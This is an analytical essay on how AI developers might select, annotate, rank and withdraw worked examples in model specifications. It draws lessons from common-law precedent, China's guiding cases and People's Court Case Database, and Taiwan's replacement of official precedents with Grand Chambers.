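# What guiding cases, restatements and casebooks suggest about choosing examples for AI model specifications

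## Model specifications, worked examples and legal precedents

A model specification, or model spec, is a document in which an AI developer states how its models should behave. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its first in 2024 and keeps revising it; its *Model Release Notes* list an update on August 18, 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own document a constitution and published a rewritten version in January 2026. Both documents contain broad aims, a few firm prohibitions and much guidance that falls between the two. OpenAI's also contains worked examples, each with a short request, an answer OpenAI approves of and usually one it does not.

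A worked example of this sort is called an exemplar. It is a concrete case with an approved answer, selected to guide later decisions. The exemplars in force at one time form an exemplar set, and they may be kept in the spec, in a training set or in a store that a model searches. Courts have long used something similar, the precedent, which is a past decision that later decision-makers must follow or at least take into account. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's task to the relation between a written constitution and case law, because no constitution can anticipate every case and somebody has to rule on the messy ones.

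### Why a rule leaves cases open

Two sensible readers can apply the rule "minimize harm" differently without either misreading it. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, a user says they run a small shop and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. One reader would answer, because shopkeepers lose money to theft and a refusal protects nobody. Another would hesitate, because nobody can check that the shop exists and a thief could use the list too. OpenAI settled the case by stipulating the answer. It approved a list of common methods and marked "I can't help with that" as wrong. It conceded that people might misuse even tips on deterring theft, but classed that as human misuse, to be handled under its usage policies.

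*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two-word rule and points out that "harm" can mean only physical injury or also include emotional and reputational damage, and that a model may switch unpredictably between the two meanings. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave two reasons why rule-makers cannot close such gaps in advance: they do not know which situations will come up, and they have not settled what they want in situations they never pictured. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) applies these reasons to AI. Both apply to the shop request, since the rule-maker cannot know who is asking and may never have decided how much help to thieves is acceptable for the sake of helping shopkeepers.

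One way to reduce ambiguity is to write better rules. He et al. tested this on 5,000 real-world scenarios from the WildChat dataset and found that revising ambiguous rules made a panel of interpreters agree more often. They grant that vague wording can be useful, because a broad standard adapts to events that a precise one would miss. But they object that courts can police how a vague law is read, through appeals for example, while the methods developers use to train models have no equivalent. In the October version of its spec, OpenAI (2025) gives a different reason to be specific: some priorities are hard to put into general words, and specific instructions can show how to balance two goals where a formula would fail.

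OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but that even a more capable model cannot work out from intelligence alone which trade-offs to make between values on which people disagree. That seems correct, but it shows only that someone has to make the choice, and leaves open whether examples are the best way to convey it to the model. Anthropic leans the other way in announcing its constitution. It prefers to explain its reasons and let the model generalize, and keeps bright-line rules for a few high-stakes matters, because rigid rules go wrong in unforeseen situations. An exemplar doesn't fit neatly into either approach, because it is as specific as a rule about its own facts but doesn't specify how far it applies beyond them.

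### Four routes from an exemplar to a model

The most obvious way for an example in a spec to reach the model is through people, who read it and then design training and tests. OpenAI describes the primary audience of its spec as humans, specifically its own employees, users, outside developers, researchers and policymakers, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude. In one example from OpenAI's spec, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply sets out a structured plan, and the disapproved one opens with ethical questions for the founder. Two employees who disagree about preachiness can use this pair to argue about a specific case. OpenAI's own standard for a substantive rule is that one reader could write an answer to a realistic prompt and another could recognize whether it follows the rule.

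Case-specific guidance can also be given to graders. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a suite of 596 test prompts covering 225 clauses of OpenAI's spec, each with a short rubric that explains what compliance means in that scenario. In one, a developer has set up "HaikuBot", which must always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. Under the rubric, only a single haiku complies. An automated grader, itself a language model, receives the spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the reply from 1 to 7. A reply passes if the median of five scores is 6 or 7. To check the rubrics, OpenAI had people label invented replies as compliant or not and compared the verdicts. Guo and Wolfe write that the spec should in theory be enough for the grader, but that in practice the rubrics made grading more accurate. They do not say by how much,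 but OpenAI itself is reporting that a capable model given the full spec does better with a note on the particular case.

Examples can also become training data. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its internal weights so that the effect lasts after the examples are gone. For this, Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to generate conversations in which the constitution might matter, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses. The practice grew out of an earlier method, Constitutional AI, which He and colleagues describe step by step. A model answers a harmful request, a copy of the model criticizes the answer in light of one randomly drawn principle, and the original model revises it. After several rounds, the developer trains a new model on the revisions. Because the rules are used to produce the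 examples, if the critic applies "harm" narrowly on one draw and broadly on the next, both readings go into the training set.

Finally, a developer or user can put a few solved cases in the prompt before the new one. This is called in-context learning, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with a prompt that pairs a few English words with their French equivalents and ends at "cheese", which the model should complete with "fromage". A prompt can also include a whole policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that take a developer's written policy and a piece of content and decide whether the content breaks the policy. A developer could include worked cases in such a policy. Older safety classifiers learn a policy only from thousands of labelled examples, so developers have to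 retrain them when the policy changes. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the newer models.

What a model learns from the same material can depend on whether it gets that material in the prompt or through fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods with invented facts and questions that required a small inference. A model fine-tuned on descriptions of fictional celebrities, with the name always first, scored near zero when given the description and asked for the name. With the same dataset in the prompt, it was nearly perfect. The gap was smaller on other tests, and fine-tuning matched or sometimes beat prompting once the researchers had a model write out inferences from the data and added them to the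 training set. The facts concerned made-up people and animals, so the results are suggestive at most for judgments about conduct. Prompt length also matters for large sets of examples. The researchers cut their biggest datasets to an eighth of their size before putting them in a prompt, partly because longer text caused interference.

Withdrawing an exemplar, which means formally deciding that it no longer guides later decisions, is also easier when the exemplar is in a prompt than when the model was trained on it. A developer can delete a paragraph from a prompt in a minute but can't delete one example from a model's weights in that way.

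### How courts use past decisions

In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, a single decision of a higher court binds the courts below it, a doctrine called stare decisis ("standing by things decided"). A US federal trial judge, for example, must follow the court of appeals for that circuit and cannot overrule it. Appeal courts generally follow their own earlier decisions too, and can overrule one only if they think it wrong, often plainly wrong. *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that even a mistaken decision binds until it is overruled. Individuals rarely treat their own past choices this way; they use them as a shortcut and reconsider when in doubt. A developer's exemplar falls somewhere between the two, because its author can rewrite it later but a grader has to accept the current version.

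Civil-law systems developed in continental Europe around written codes, and officially their courts decide cases from the code. Article 5 of the French civil code forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case. But under the doctrine of jurisprudence constante, a long series of decisions that agree on a point is highly persuasive to later courts. A single ruling cannot settle the point as it can under stare decisis. Louisiana's private law descends from French and Spanish codes, and its courts have not always distinguished the two doctrines.

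Caputo compares judges and AI models using only the common law, but suggests in a footnote that jurisprudence constante might be worth studying, and cites a 1929 article that describes it as possibly the better doctrine. Under that doctrine, a line of agreeing decisions carries more weight than a single one. A developer could likewise require several exemplars that agree before giving a point much weight, instead of letting one exemplar settle it. This would be slower and take more examples, but it would limit the damage from a single bad one. China's courts also work from codes, but take a different approach. The Supreme People's Court selects, edits and numbers decided cases, called guiding cases, for all courts to consult and follow.

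A later court follows the ruling in an earlier case, a rule that applies beyond the two parties and is drawn from the facts, outcome and reasons. Suppose a trustee who holds property for one person wrongfully gives it to another, who pays nothing and suspects nothing, and the court orders the recipient to give it back. The court's reasons explain why receiving the property as a gift matters, even though the trustee had the legal power to transfer it. The ruling is that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying, must restore it. Many published cases also carry a headnote, a short statement of the rule that an editor or court writes and places above the case. Headnotes are useful, but common-law judges are wary of fixed wording. Even the exact wording of a court's own ruling does not bind later courts, which work out the ruling from the judgment as a whole.

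They have good reason to be wary, because the same facts can support broad or narrow rulings. In the encyclopedia's example, a court held a manufacturer liable after someone fell ill from drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The case might govern beverages, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The court's reasons usually show which. The tobacco exemplar in OpenAI's spec is harder to interpret because it doesn't include its reasons. It has facts (the request), an outcome (the approved plan) and something like a headnote, a label that describes the bad reply as demanding an ethical justification. The reasons are in the section it illustrates, on assuming good intentions. A reader can form a view on whether the exemplar also covers a casino or a brand of flavoured vapes with cartoon packaging, but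 can't be sure from the exemplar alone. Reasons may matter to models as well as to readers. Anthropic's alignment researchers reported in 2026 that training on demonstrations of good behavior often fell short, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others worked better.

A court can also decline to follow a precedent because the new case differs in a way that matters, which lawyers call distinguishing. For example, a later court may let a recipient who paid nothing for the trust property keep it if the recipient has since relied on the gift by pledging the property as security for a loan. The encyclopedia gives two formal limits on distinguishing. The new ruling must keep all the conditions of the old one and add to them, and it must still produce the old result on the old facts. In the shopkeeper example, a model might answer the general question about shoplifting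 but refuse one about defeating a particular brand of security tag, which would narrow the exemplar without contradicting it. These limits are loose because no two cases are identical. A decision-maker who wants to escape a precedent can nearly always find some difference, and the hard part is saying which differences count.

### Three questions for an exemplar set

Researchers have begun to build an AI counterpart to case law. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) observe that any specification will sometimes be an incomplete guide, and they include repositories of past decisions among the possible remedies. Whoever maintains such a repository has to decide which exemplars to include. Most court cases set no precedent, because the parties agree on the law and dispute only what happened. OpenAI says it is similarly selective, keeping few examples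 and preferring hard prompts near a boundary. Maintainers also need a way to handle conflicting exemplars, whether by ranking them, distinguishing them or withdrawing one. As the set grows, they must also work out how to keep a model's judgments consistent with all of it, since each new exemplar may conflict with an existing one and no prompt has room for them all.

Evidence on these questions is scattered. The records of courts and legal publishers document how institutions select, annotate and retire cases. A written procedure is weak evidence of its own effect, so court data and experiments with judges are needed to show whether decisions change as a result. Legal theory and formal models of precedent help clarify what consistency could mean. The AI evidence consists of developers' own documents, audits that search specifications for conflicts, and experiments in which researchers change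 the examples and measure what the model does. Only these last experiments test models directly. The legal record is much older and includes a country that built a national system of selected cases from scratch.

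## How China selects, edits, ranks and withdraws guiding cases

Before 2010, Chinese judges who relied on an earlier case usually did not say so. Court rules prohibited them from referring to past decisions in judgments, and the cases that the Supreme People's Court had printed in its official gazette since the 1980s seem to have had little effect. In *Rethinking China’s Emerging Case Law System*, Xu traces part of the discomfort with precedent to imperial China, where precedents outgrew the written codes and gained a bad reputation as a way for judges to override the codes. In November 2010, the court issued a short set of Provisions that created guiding cases. It released the first four in December 2011 and added more detailed implementing rules in May 2015.

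### From a local judgment to a numbered case

A judgment from any Chinese court can become a guiding case once it has taken legal effect. Guiding Case No. 29, for example, began as a dispute between two travel agencies in Tianjin, one of which had used the other's abbreviated name online. Basic and intermediate courts recommend cases to their provincial high court, which can recommend them to the Supreme People's Court.

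The Provisions of the Supreme People's Court (2010) list five kinds of suitable case: those that have attracted wide public concern; those where the law is worded only in general terms; those that are typical; those that are difficult, complicated or new; and those that can offer guidance in some other way. The list gives reasons for picking a case but does little to exclude any, because it covers both typical cases and new ones, which are nearly opposites, and its last category admits anything. A spec writer could still borrow the second criterion, which directs attention to general rules like "minimize harm", where readers most need to see an application.

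The court's Case Guidance Office then selects and edits candidates and passes them to the Adjudication Committee, which alone can designate a guiding case. According to Law.asia's *Guiding cases*, the court publishes the result in its gazette, on its website and in the *People's Court Daily*. Every guiding case has a serial number, and the court usually releases several at once on a common theme. By May 2024 it had issued 229 in 40 batches, or about eighteen a year, in a system that decides tens of millions of cases a year.

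### The seven parts, and the one that judges follow

Every guiding case follows a fixed template. China Justice Observer's *How China's Guiding Case System Works* (2020) explains what the court expects in each part.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Title | The parties' names and the type of claim |
| Keywords | Usually no more than seven |
| Main points | Usually one paragraph with the rule, idea or method that may guide similar cases |
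| Legal provisions | The laws and article numbers most relevant to the main points |
| Facts | A short, accurate account, with more detail where the facts bear on the main points |
| Holding | The course and result of the litigation |
| Reasons | Why the ruling was correct and fair, with a focus on the main issues or disagreements |

The title of No. 29 is *Tianjin China Youth Travel Service v. Tianjin Guoqing International Travel Agency*, followed by the type of dispute, unauthorized use of another's enterprise name. Its main points are a single sentence about search advertising. A business commits unfair competition if it uses another's abbreviated name without permission as a paid keyword to rank higher in search results, but only if the abbreviation already works as a trade name and the public is confused as a result. The remaining parts cover the relevant law and the facts of the dispute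 between the two agencies.

Judges have to follow a guiding case's main points, which are its headnote. The China Guiding Cases Project (2015), a research group at Stanford Law School, explains that under the implementing rules, a court should quote a guiding case's number and main points in the reasons for its judgment if the new case resembles the guiding case in its basic facts and applicable law. A judge may use a guiding case as a reason but not as the legal basis of the ruling, because officially only legislation can provide that. Xu adds that no official text explains what legal effect a guiding case has, or what happens to a court that ignores one.

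Judges at the Supreme People's Court think guiding cases differ from common-law precedents mainly because they come with ready-made main points, where a Chinese judge can read the rule directly. This saves labor and should make interpretations more uniform. It also makes judges rely heavily on one paragraph written by an editor, and those paragraphs have a mixed record.

The defendant in No. 29 had put the other agency's name in the source code of its website, a fact that the main points leave out. The China Guiding Cases Project asks what a court should do with a later defendant who uses a rival's name only in source code and bids on no keywords. A judge who follows the main points would probably find that the guiding case does not apply, while one who reads the facts has good reason to think it does. The group also criticizes No. 10, on when a court may revoke a company's resolution. Its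 main points direct courts to check whether the resolution's content violates the company's articles of association. They omit the prior question of whether the content is lawful, although the same article of the Company Law covers both.

Other headnotes err in the opposite direction. According to the China Guiding Cases Project's *New rules on how to cite the Guiding Cases and more*, quite a few address issues beyond the facts of the original judgments. The editor has then laid down a rule that wasn't needed to decide the dispute, and the facts don't help later judges work out how far it goes. Editors may also add to the original court's reasoning, as long as they don't contradict it. Judges therefore consult an edited version of the judgment, which sometimes contains new content.

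These problems are more serious because the rules give the court no way to revise a guiding case. The court can withdraw a case or issue a new one that replaces it, so correcting the sentence in No. 29 would take a second guiding case on the same subject.

### Where a judge looks first

In July 2020 the court extended the duty to consult cases well beyond guiding cases. Judges must now search for similar decisions when someone proposes to send a case to a meeting of specialized judges or to the court's adjudication committee, when the applicable principle is unclear or unsettled, and when a court president or division head asks for a search. A catch-all covers other circumstances. Library of Congress' *China* (2020) gives the order of the search:

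1. guiding cases
2. typical cases, which are edited model cases from the Supreme People's Court, and that court's own judgments
3. model cases and judgments from the high court of the province
4. judgments of the next court up and of the judge's own court

A judge who finds a similar case at one level need not look at the levels below. Judges must follow a guiding case unless it conflicts with a later law or judicial interpretation (a binding text in which the Supreme People's Court explains how to apply a statute), and they may take other kinds of cases into account. Among these other cases, they should prefer those from the past three years.

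This order reduces the searching a judge has to do, and a judge never has to weigh a guiding case against lower-court rulings. But a judge who stops at a guiding case from 2012 may not notice that provincial courts have since moved away from it. The rules provide a separate procedure for settling inconsistencies that a search turns up, but a judge who stops early will find fewer of them. The three-year preference is cruder but, like any such cutoff, I think it is more useful than it looks, because old decisions drop out of view without anybody having to rule that they were wrong. Guiding cases are exempt from this preference, so somebody has to withdraw them deliberately.

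When a party relies on a guiding case, the court must state in its judgment whether it followed the case and why. For other cases, it may reply in any suitable way, including orally. *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), a post on legal scholar Susan Finder's blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, points out that the judge records the search in an internal report that the parties and their lawyers cannot see, so the court's reply is their only check on whether the search was accurate. Yuan Ye, a law student who interned at one of the Supreme People's Court's circuit courts in 2018, describes a good example of such a report on the same blog. A judge's assistant had cited several rulings that supported a proposed outcome, found one that went the other way and answered it point by point. Yuan thought it a pity that none of this would appear in the judgment, where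 a later judge looking for help with the contrary ruling would find the outcome but not the analysis.

### The People's Court Case Database

On February 27, 2024, the Supreme People's Court opened a public database of edited cases. It contains the guiding cases and a larger class of reference cases, which rank just below them. It opened with 3,711 cases, including 1,643 civil and 1,453 criminal cases. The court had admitted that its existing case guidance was unstandardized, late, unsystematic, inconsistent and hard to search, according to Gu's (2024) newspaper report on the launch, *人民法院案例库上线并向社会开放*.

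Chinese criminal law punishes the abuse of "family members" but does not define the term. One of these reference cases extends it to people who live together in a stable relationship that amounts to family life. Other cases accompanied a change in the rules. The authorities issued new standards for drunk driving in December 2023, and within a few months the court added a group of cases that applied them. A developer that rewrites a clause of its spec could likewise add new examples, since those written for the old wording may mislead readers about the new one.

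Lower courts, universities, other institutions and members of the public can propose reference cases. According to Finder's *Update on the People's Court Case Database*, judges in the relevant division of the Supreme People's Court then discuss whether the decision in a case applies the law properly, is well reasoned and promotes the right values. If they approve, the division reports the case to one of the court's leaders. Next, the Research Office checks format and substance, with outside help where needed, and the case receives a number. Finder's impression is that a reference case goes through more reviews than a typical case but needs fewer approvals than a guiding case.

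The court put these procedures into 30 articles that took effect on May 8, 2024. Article 4 generally limits the database to two reference cases on any specific legal issue, according to the excerpts translated in Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*. Article 19 directs courts to search the database when they hear a case, and Article 21 requires them to respond in the judgment if a party cites a case from it. The 2020 rules were less strict, allowing courts to respond orally when the cited case ranked below a guiding case. As with guiding cases, a judge may draw on the reasons and headnote of a reference case but may not use it as the legal basis for a ruling.

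The database had 4,338 cases after ten months. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Firm Guiding Hand of the Supreme People's Court and Administrative Cases* reports 5,216 reference cases on December 23, 2025, and the court itself counted 5,332 cases in total on February 2, 2026. The database is still far smaller than China Judgments Online, the public archive of unedited judgments, which has collected more than 140 million documents.

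Limiting each issue to two cases helps avoid conflicts, because two cases are much easier to reconcile than twenty. But several judges in Finder's informal survey of experienced judges in major cities said the database had too few cases in a given area of law to make comparisons. An area can have more cases without exceeding the limit, since it contains many issues, but both the limit and the shortage affect how readers learn where a rule stops. One case shows that a rule applies to its own facts, but readers need a second case, with slightly different facts and the opposite result, to see which difference matters.

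The procedural scholar Wang Yaxin made a related argument when the first guiding cases appeared. No. 2 concerns what happens to the original judgment when parties settle out of court while an appeal is pending. In *一审判决效力与二审中的诉讼外和解协议*, Wang (2012) varied the facts of that case to show how its rule could adjust to new circumstances and stay consistent. Wang wanted guiding cases to form series over time, with No. 2 at the start or in the middle of one. If a developer has room for only two exemplars on an issue, Wang's approach suggests choosing one on each side of the line.

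### How a case loses its force

Under the 2015 rules, a guiding case stops guiding later decisions if it conflicts with a new law, administrative regulation or judicial interpretation, or if a new guiding case replaces it. The largest known use of this procedure came with China's Civil Code, which took effect on January 1, 2021. The Supreme People's Court reviewed 591 judicial interpretations and related documents, kept 364 unchanged, amended 111 and repealed 116. It also reviewed 139 guiding cases and withdrew two.

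China Justice Observer's *Supreme Court Issues Interpretations on Civil Code* (2021) reports these totals but doesn't give the two cases' numbers or the reasons for their withdrawal. They appear to be Nos. 9 and 20, and the timing suggests that the court withdrew them because they conflicted with newer law. The court repealed about a fifth of the interpretations but withdrew fewer than 2 percent of the guiding cases. Age probably explains part of the difference, because the oldest guiding case was nine years old and some interpretations were decades old. Many guiding cases also have nothing to do with civil law. Still, the court could amend an interpretation that was partly out of date, but it had to keep or withdraw a guiding case whole.

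Reference cases are easier to change. The 2024 procedures let the court update or delete those that are no longer appropriate, and China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues Guidelines for Chinese Court Case Database* (2024) lists this "dynamic adjustment" among the main subjects of the rules. When it launched the database, the court promised to keep adding cases and to remove and replace old ones. The published totals show only the net change, so they don't reveal how often the court removes cases.

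Typical cases have no such procedure. The court's gazette has printed them since 1985, and Finder counted about ten kinds that the court issues regularly. In the last two months of 2025, the court issued or helped issue nearly two dozen groups of typical cases. Finder found no mechanism for checking whether the older ones are still valid. Moving the approved ones into the database would make them easier to find, but someone would first have to review decades of cases for timeliness and consistency, which would take a lot of staff time.

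### Complaints from users, and the court's answers

One judge in Finder's survey found the database's case descriptions too abstract, with too many facts missing. The editors also remove the parties' names and the original case numbers, so a judge who wants the missing facts has trouble finding the judgment. Finder suspects that the designers kept the texts short to reach ordinary citizens as well as judges. That aim is reasonable, but it conflicts with the needs of a judge deciding whether two cases are alike. The drafters had asked for comments on the database before its release, but none of the judges in the survey had given any.

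Li Hui, a researcher and member of China's national legislature, complained that the database was slow to admit new kinds of case and had few on data compliance, the ethics of algorithms or digital intellectual property. Li asked for a fast track. Cao Yin (2026) reports in *Feedback helps top court upgrade case database*, an article for the state-run *China Daily*, that the court held several discussions with Li and another legislator, gathered opinions from companies and researchers, and widened the database's coverage. Li was satisfied. The article doesn't say how long a case takes to enter the database, so it is hard to tell whether admission became faster or only the range of subjects grew.

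The review causes some delay. Finder expects the newest questions to appear in the archive of raw judgments before they reach the database. The court's president, Zhang Jun, favors typical cases partly because the court can issue them sooner than a judicial interpretation or policy document and people find them easier to understand. The court's maritime figures fit this preference for lighter procedures. Between 2022 and 2024 it released seven guiding cases and 33 typical cases on maritime matters, and added 138 maritime cases to the database.

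The labels for the different kinds of case have also become confusing. Only the Supreme People's Court may call a court decision a guiding case, but China's prosecutors publish guiding cases of their own. The 2020 search rules used a name much like "reference case" for the model cases of provincial high courts, and the 2024 database then used "reference case" for a different kind of case. The drafters of the database procedures explained in a separate article that the new reference cases outrank everything except guiding cases. No comparable guidance defines typical cases or ranks them against each other.

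*The Evolution, Structure, and Challenges of China's Case Guidance System* (Cao Yiyang, *Tsinghua China Law Review*, 2026) argues that inconsistent names lead to mistaken citations and that many judges are confused about which cases outrank which. Cao also finds that the sources are growing in number with no coordinated way to resolve conflicts between them or withdraw cases, and argues that these problems are partly why courts rule inconsistently in similar cases. Cao proposes a clear ranking, standard names, a single procedure for conflict and withdrawal, and one database for the scattered collections. The court has built much of the database, but no procedure yet covers every collection, so withdrawing a guiding case does not affect a typical case from years earlier that states the same outdated rule.

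### What an exemplar should record, and who should approve it

The Chinese template is a good starting point for an exemplar in a model spec. It separates the rule, facts, outcome and reasons, and lists the legal provisions that the case interprets. A developer could likewise list the clauses that each exemplar illustrates. When a clause changes, the maintainers can find the affected exemplars without rereading the whole set.

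The template needs some additions. No. 29 suggests that an editor should compare the headnote with the facts and account for every important fact the headnote omits. In OpenAI's shoplifting example, the user claims to run a shop. A headnote that approved "general questions about shoplifting methods" would omit that claim, and a grader could not tell whether the answer depended on it. The exemplar should also state which part prevails if the headnote and the facts conflict. Judges have trouble tracing the original cases behind guiding cases, so it would help to link each exemplar to the full conversation. Since the editors of guiding cases can add reasons, it would also help to mark anything added to an exemplar later. An exemplar also needs a date, a rank, a current status and a version number, so that its maintainers can correct one sentence without replacing the whole exemplar and graders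 can tell which text they applied.

The Chinese record is less clear about who should approve an example. Song (2011), in *判例生成与中国案例指导制度*, objected that guiding cases get their authority from the Supreme People's Court's administrative power to select them, whereas precedents normally get it from the rank of the court that decided them. Song wanted the Supreme People's Court and the provincial high courts to select from their own decisions. An AI developer has no hierarchy of courts, so the authority of its examples has to come from whoever approves them. That makes it more important to name the approver and publish the reasons for a choice.

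Review also takes a lot of senior people's time. Finder surmises that Supreme People's Court judges now spend a good part of their working week selecting database cases. Local courts proudly announce that the database has accepted one of their cases, and Finder infers that acceptance helps their performance ratings. Proposers with that incentive should not make the final decision on their own submissions. A developer could let many people propose exemplars, have graders try each one on fresh cases before it takes effect, and require a senior body's approval only for the few that override others. The rest could expire after a fixed period unless someone renews them, which would extend the courts' three-year preference to a set nobody has time to review in full.

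## Taiwan's abolished precedents and other ways courts settle conflicting rulings

Taiwan selected official precedents for about ninety years. Its two highest courts, the Supreme Court for civil and criminal cases and the Supreme Administrative Court for disputes with the government, each picked some of their own rulings for other judges to follow. On July 4, 2019, Taiwan ended this practice and gave the job of resolving conflicting rulings to new panels called Grand Chambers, which answer disputed legal questions in pending cases.

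### Precedents and resolutions before 2019

A ruling could become a precedent if it explained a legal concept fully or separated two ideas that people often confused. The court's judges met, voted to select it and reported their choice to the Judicial Yuan, which administers Taiwan's courts. Yang Shu-ting's guide on the legal website Legis-Pedia, *什麼是大法庭制度？（上）* (2023), gives an example from 1952. Under that precedent, a private document must be genuine to have any formal value as evidence, and only then does a court ask whether its contents bear on the dispute. This rule could be a section of an evidence code, since a judge can apply it without knowing who the parties were or what the document was.

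The judges could also issue a resolution, which did not have to come from a ruling. They wrote out the competing answers to a legal question and voted for one. In 2017 the Supreme Court did this for property that one person owns but registers in a friend's name. Courts had disagreed about whether the friend could validly transfer the property to a third person without the owner's permission. Some had said yes, because the friend was the registered owner, and others had said no, because the friend had broken the agreement. A third view made the answer depend on whether the recipient acted in bad faith. The judges chose the first view, reasoning that the agreement was a private matter between the owner and the friend. Yang argues that some answer was needed, because lower courts and the public could not tell which view would win.

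Lower courts usually followed precedents and resolutions, even though neither were legislation. A judge who preferred another view knew that the losing party could appeal and the higher court would probably reverse the decision. Taiwan's constitutional court treated both much like government orders, so people could challenge a precedent or resolution if a final judgment against them had relied on it.

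Some justices thought even this understated the precedents' force. The majority in Interpretation No. 687 refused to let a lower-court judge ask the constitutional court to review a precedent. In a partial dissent, Justices Hsu Tzong-li and Lin Tzu-yi thought the majority had probably reasoned that a judge who disagreed with a precedent could explain why and not apply it. They answered that precedents undoubtedly bound judges in law, and that without a right to ask for review, a judge's duty to check precedents against the constitution would mean almost nothing. They also called the whole precedent system constitutionally suspect.

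Yang describes two objections that contributed to its abolition. One was that even similar cases differ in their facts, so a judge who treats one case's outcome as a general principle may apply it where it doesn't fit. The other was that a court that lays down general rules is doing the legislature's work. The law firm Baker McKenzie adds that the parties had no part in the process.

The second objection matters less for an AI developer, because a developer is entitled to make general rules for its own models, but the first applies in full. A judge who doubts the headnote of a Chinese guiding case can at least read the facts below it, whereas only the headnote survived for some of Taiwan's oldest precedents.

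### Sorting the old precedents

The legislature passed the reform on December 7, 2018. Under Article 57-1 of the Court Organization Act, which Yang reprints, an existing Supreme Court precedent no longer applies if nobody can find the full text of the original judgment. The remaining precedents have the same force as any other Supreme Court ruling. People whose final judgments relied on a precedent or resolution had three more years to challenge it before the constitutional court. A parallel article covers the Supreme Administrative Court. The judges can no longer issue resolutions, though courts may still consult the old ones.

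This test is crude because it depends only on whether the full judgment survives, however sensible or foolish the rule is. But it is quick to apply and hard to dispute. China's review of its guiding cases for the Civil Code, by contrast, removed only two. Taiwan didn't have to decide whether each precedent was right, because it ended the special status of all of them at once and left courts to deal with the bad ones in later cases.

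The surviving precedents still have some protection. They remain earlier rulings of the Supreme Court, and a panel of that court must go through the new procedure to depart from an earlier ruling.

### How a question reaches the Grand Chamber

The highest courts hear cases in panels of several judges. In the second part of the guide, *什麼是大法庭制度？（下）*, Yang (2023) explains when a panel must refer a question to the Grand Chamber. The panel must do so if the view it needs to decide its case differs from an earlier ruling of the same court, whether the earlier rulings conflict with each other or all agree. A panel may also refer a question without any conflict if the question is new, important and likely to come up often. The parties can ask for a referral, but the panel decides whether to make one.

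Before it refers a conflict, the panel writes to the other panels and asks whether they would keep the earlier view. According to Mondaq, they have 30 days to reply, and silence counts as support for the earlier view. Support from one panel, by reply or by silence, is enough to allow a referral. If every panel accepts the new view, the panel that asked can apply it without a referral. The law can therefore change without a full hearing when all the panels agree, and a panel that ignores the letter is not treated as agreeing. The drawback is that a panel can cause a full hearing by forgetting to reply.

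The Supreme Court has a civil and a criminal Grand Chamber with 11 judges each, and the Supreme Administrative Court has one with nine. The Judicial Yuan's *Introduction to the Grand Chamber* says the members include a presiding judge and one judge from the referring panel. Each court's judges elect the rest by secret ballot to two-year terms, and every panel must have at least one elected member. When the legislature passed the reform, Lin reported in the *Taipei Times* that the heads of panels could fill no more than half the seats.

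A Grand Chamber must hear oral argument, a change for the two highest courts, which according to Mondaq had held only a handful of hearings since 1927. The chamber can also invite scholars to give opinions, and they must disclose whether they worked with a party or received funding for their opinion. The chamber must explain in its written ruling why it adopted one interpretation and rejected the others, and it publishes any dissents with the ruling.

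The ruling answers only the legal question, and the referring panel must apply it when deciding the case. Formally, it binds nobody else. The Judicial Yuan contrasts this with the old precedents, which courts selected under an administrative power and which applied to every case. Consistency now depends on the duty to refer, because any later panel of the same court that disagrees with the answer must start the procedure again.

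Lower courts are now freer in theory, but they used to follow precedents largely because they expected to be reversed if they didn't, and that has not changed. The reform probably matters more to the judges of the highest courts, who can no longer settle a question by voting on it in a meeting. It only partly addresses the complaint about missing facts. The chamber has a real dispute before it and hears from both sides, but it still produces an abstract statement of law that later judges may read without the case.

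### A driver who may not have noticed the accident

In October 2023, a man driving a car in Hsinchu collided with a woman on a motorcycle, leaving her with scrapes and bruises. He drove off without helping her, calling the police or getting her consent to leave. Under Taiwanese law, a driver who injures someone and flees loses their licence, and the licensing office revoked his in July 2024. He sued and won, and the office appealed.

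The appeal depended on whether a driver who carelessly fails to notice a collision and drives on has fled. Courts had given different answers, so the appeal court sent the question to the Supreme Administrative Court. A panel there confirmed that the rulings conflicted and consulted the other panels. They did not reach agreement, so the panel referred the question to the Grand Chamber.

In November 2026, the chamber ruled that only a driver who leaves intentionally has fled, as the Central News Agency (2026) reported in *最高行大法庭統一見解 肇事逃逸吊銷駕照以故意為限*. It reasoned that the ordinary meaning of "flee" includes knowing about the accident and deciding to avoid responsibility for it. It also considered that, under the other reading, a driver who was not to blame for a fatal accident but carelessly failed to notice it could lose the right to drive for life. For delivery drivers and food-truck owners,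 losing a licence can mean losing a livelihood. Two of the nine judges dissented. The chamber left the court hearing the case to decide from the evidence whether this driver had left intentionally.

The chamber tested a general rule on the example of the blameless driver, a much harsher case than the one it was deciding, and this helped to show what was wrong with the broader reading. A developer choosing between two readings of an exemplar could usefully do the same with a few invented requests.

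Conflicts can also last for years before anyone refers them to the Grand Chamber. Yang describes one about crime victims who attach a claim for damages to a criminal prosecution. The courts had to decide whether a victim can fix the problem when a civil court receives such a claim from a criminal court and finds that it didn't qualify for that route. The Supreme Court said no in 2009 and yes in 2015. The Grand Chamber settled the matter in 2020 by allowing victims to pay the court fee and continue, partly because this resolves the whole dispute at once.

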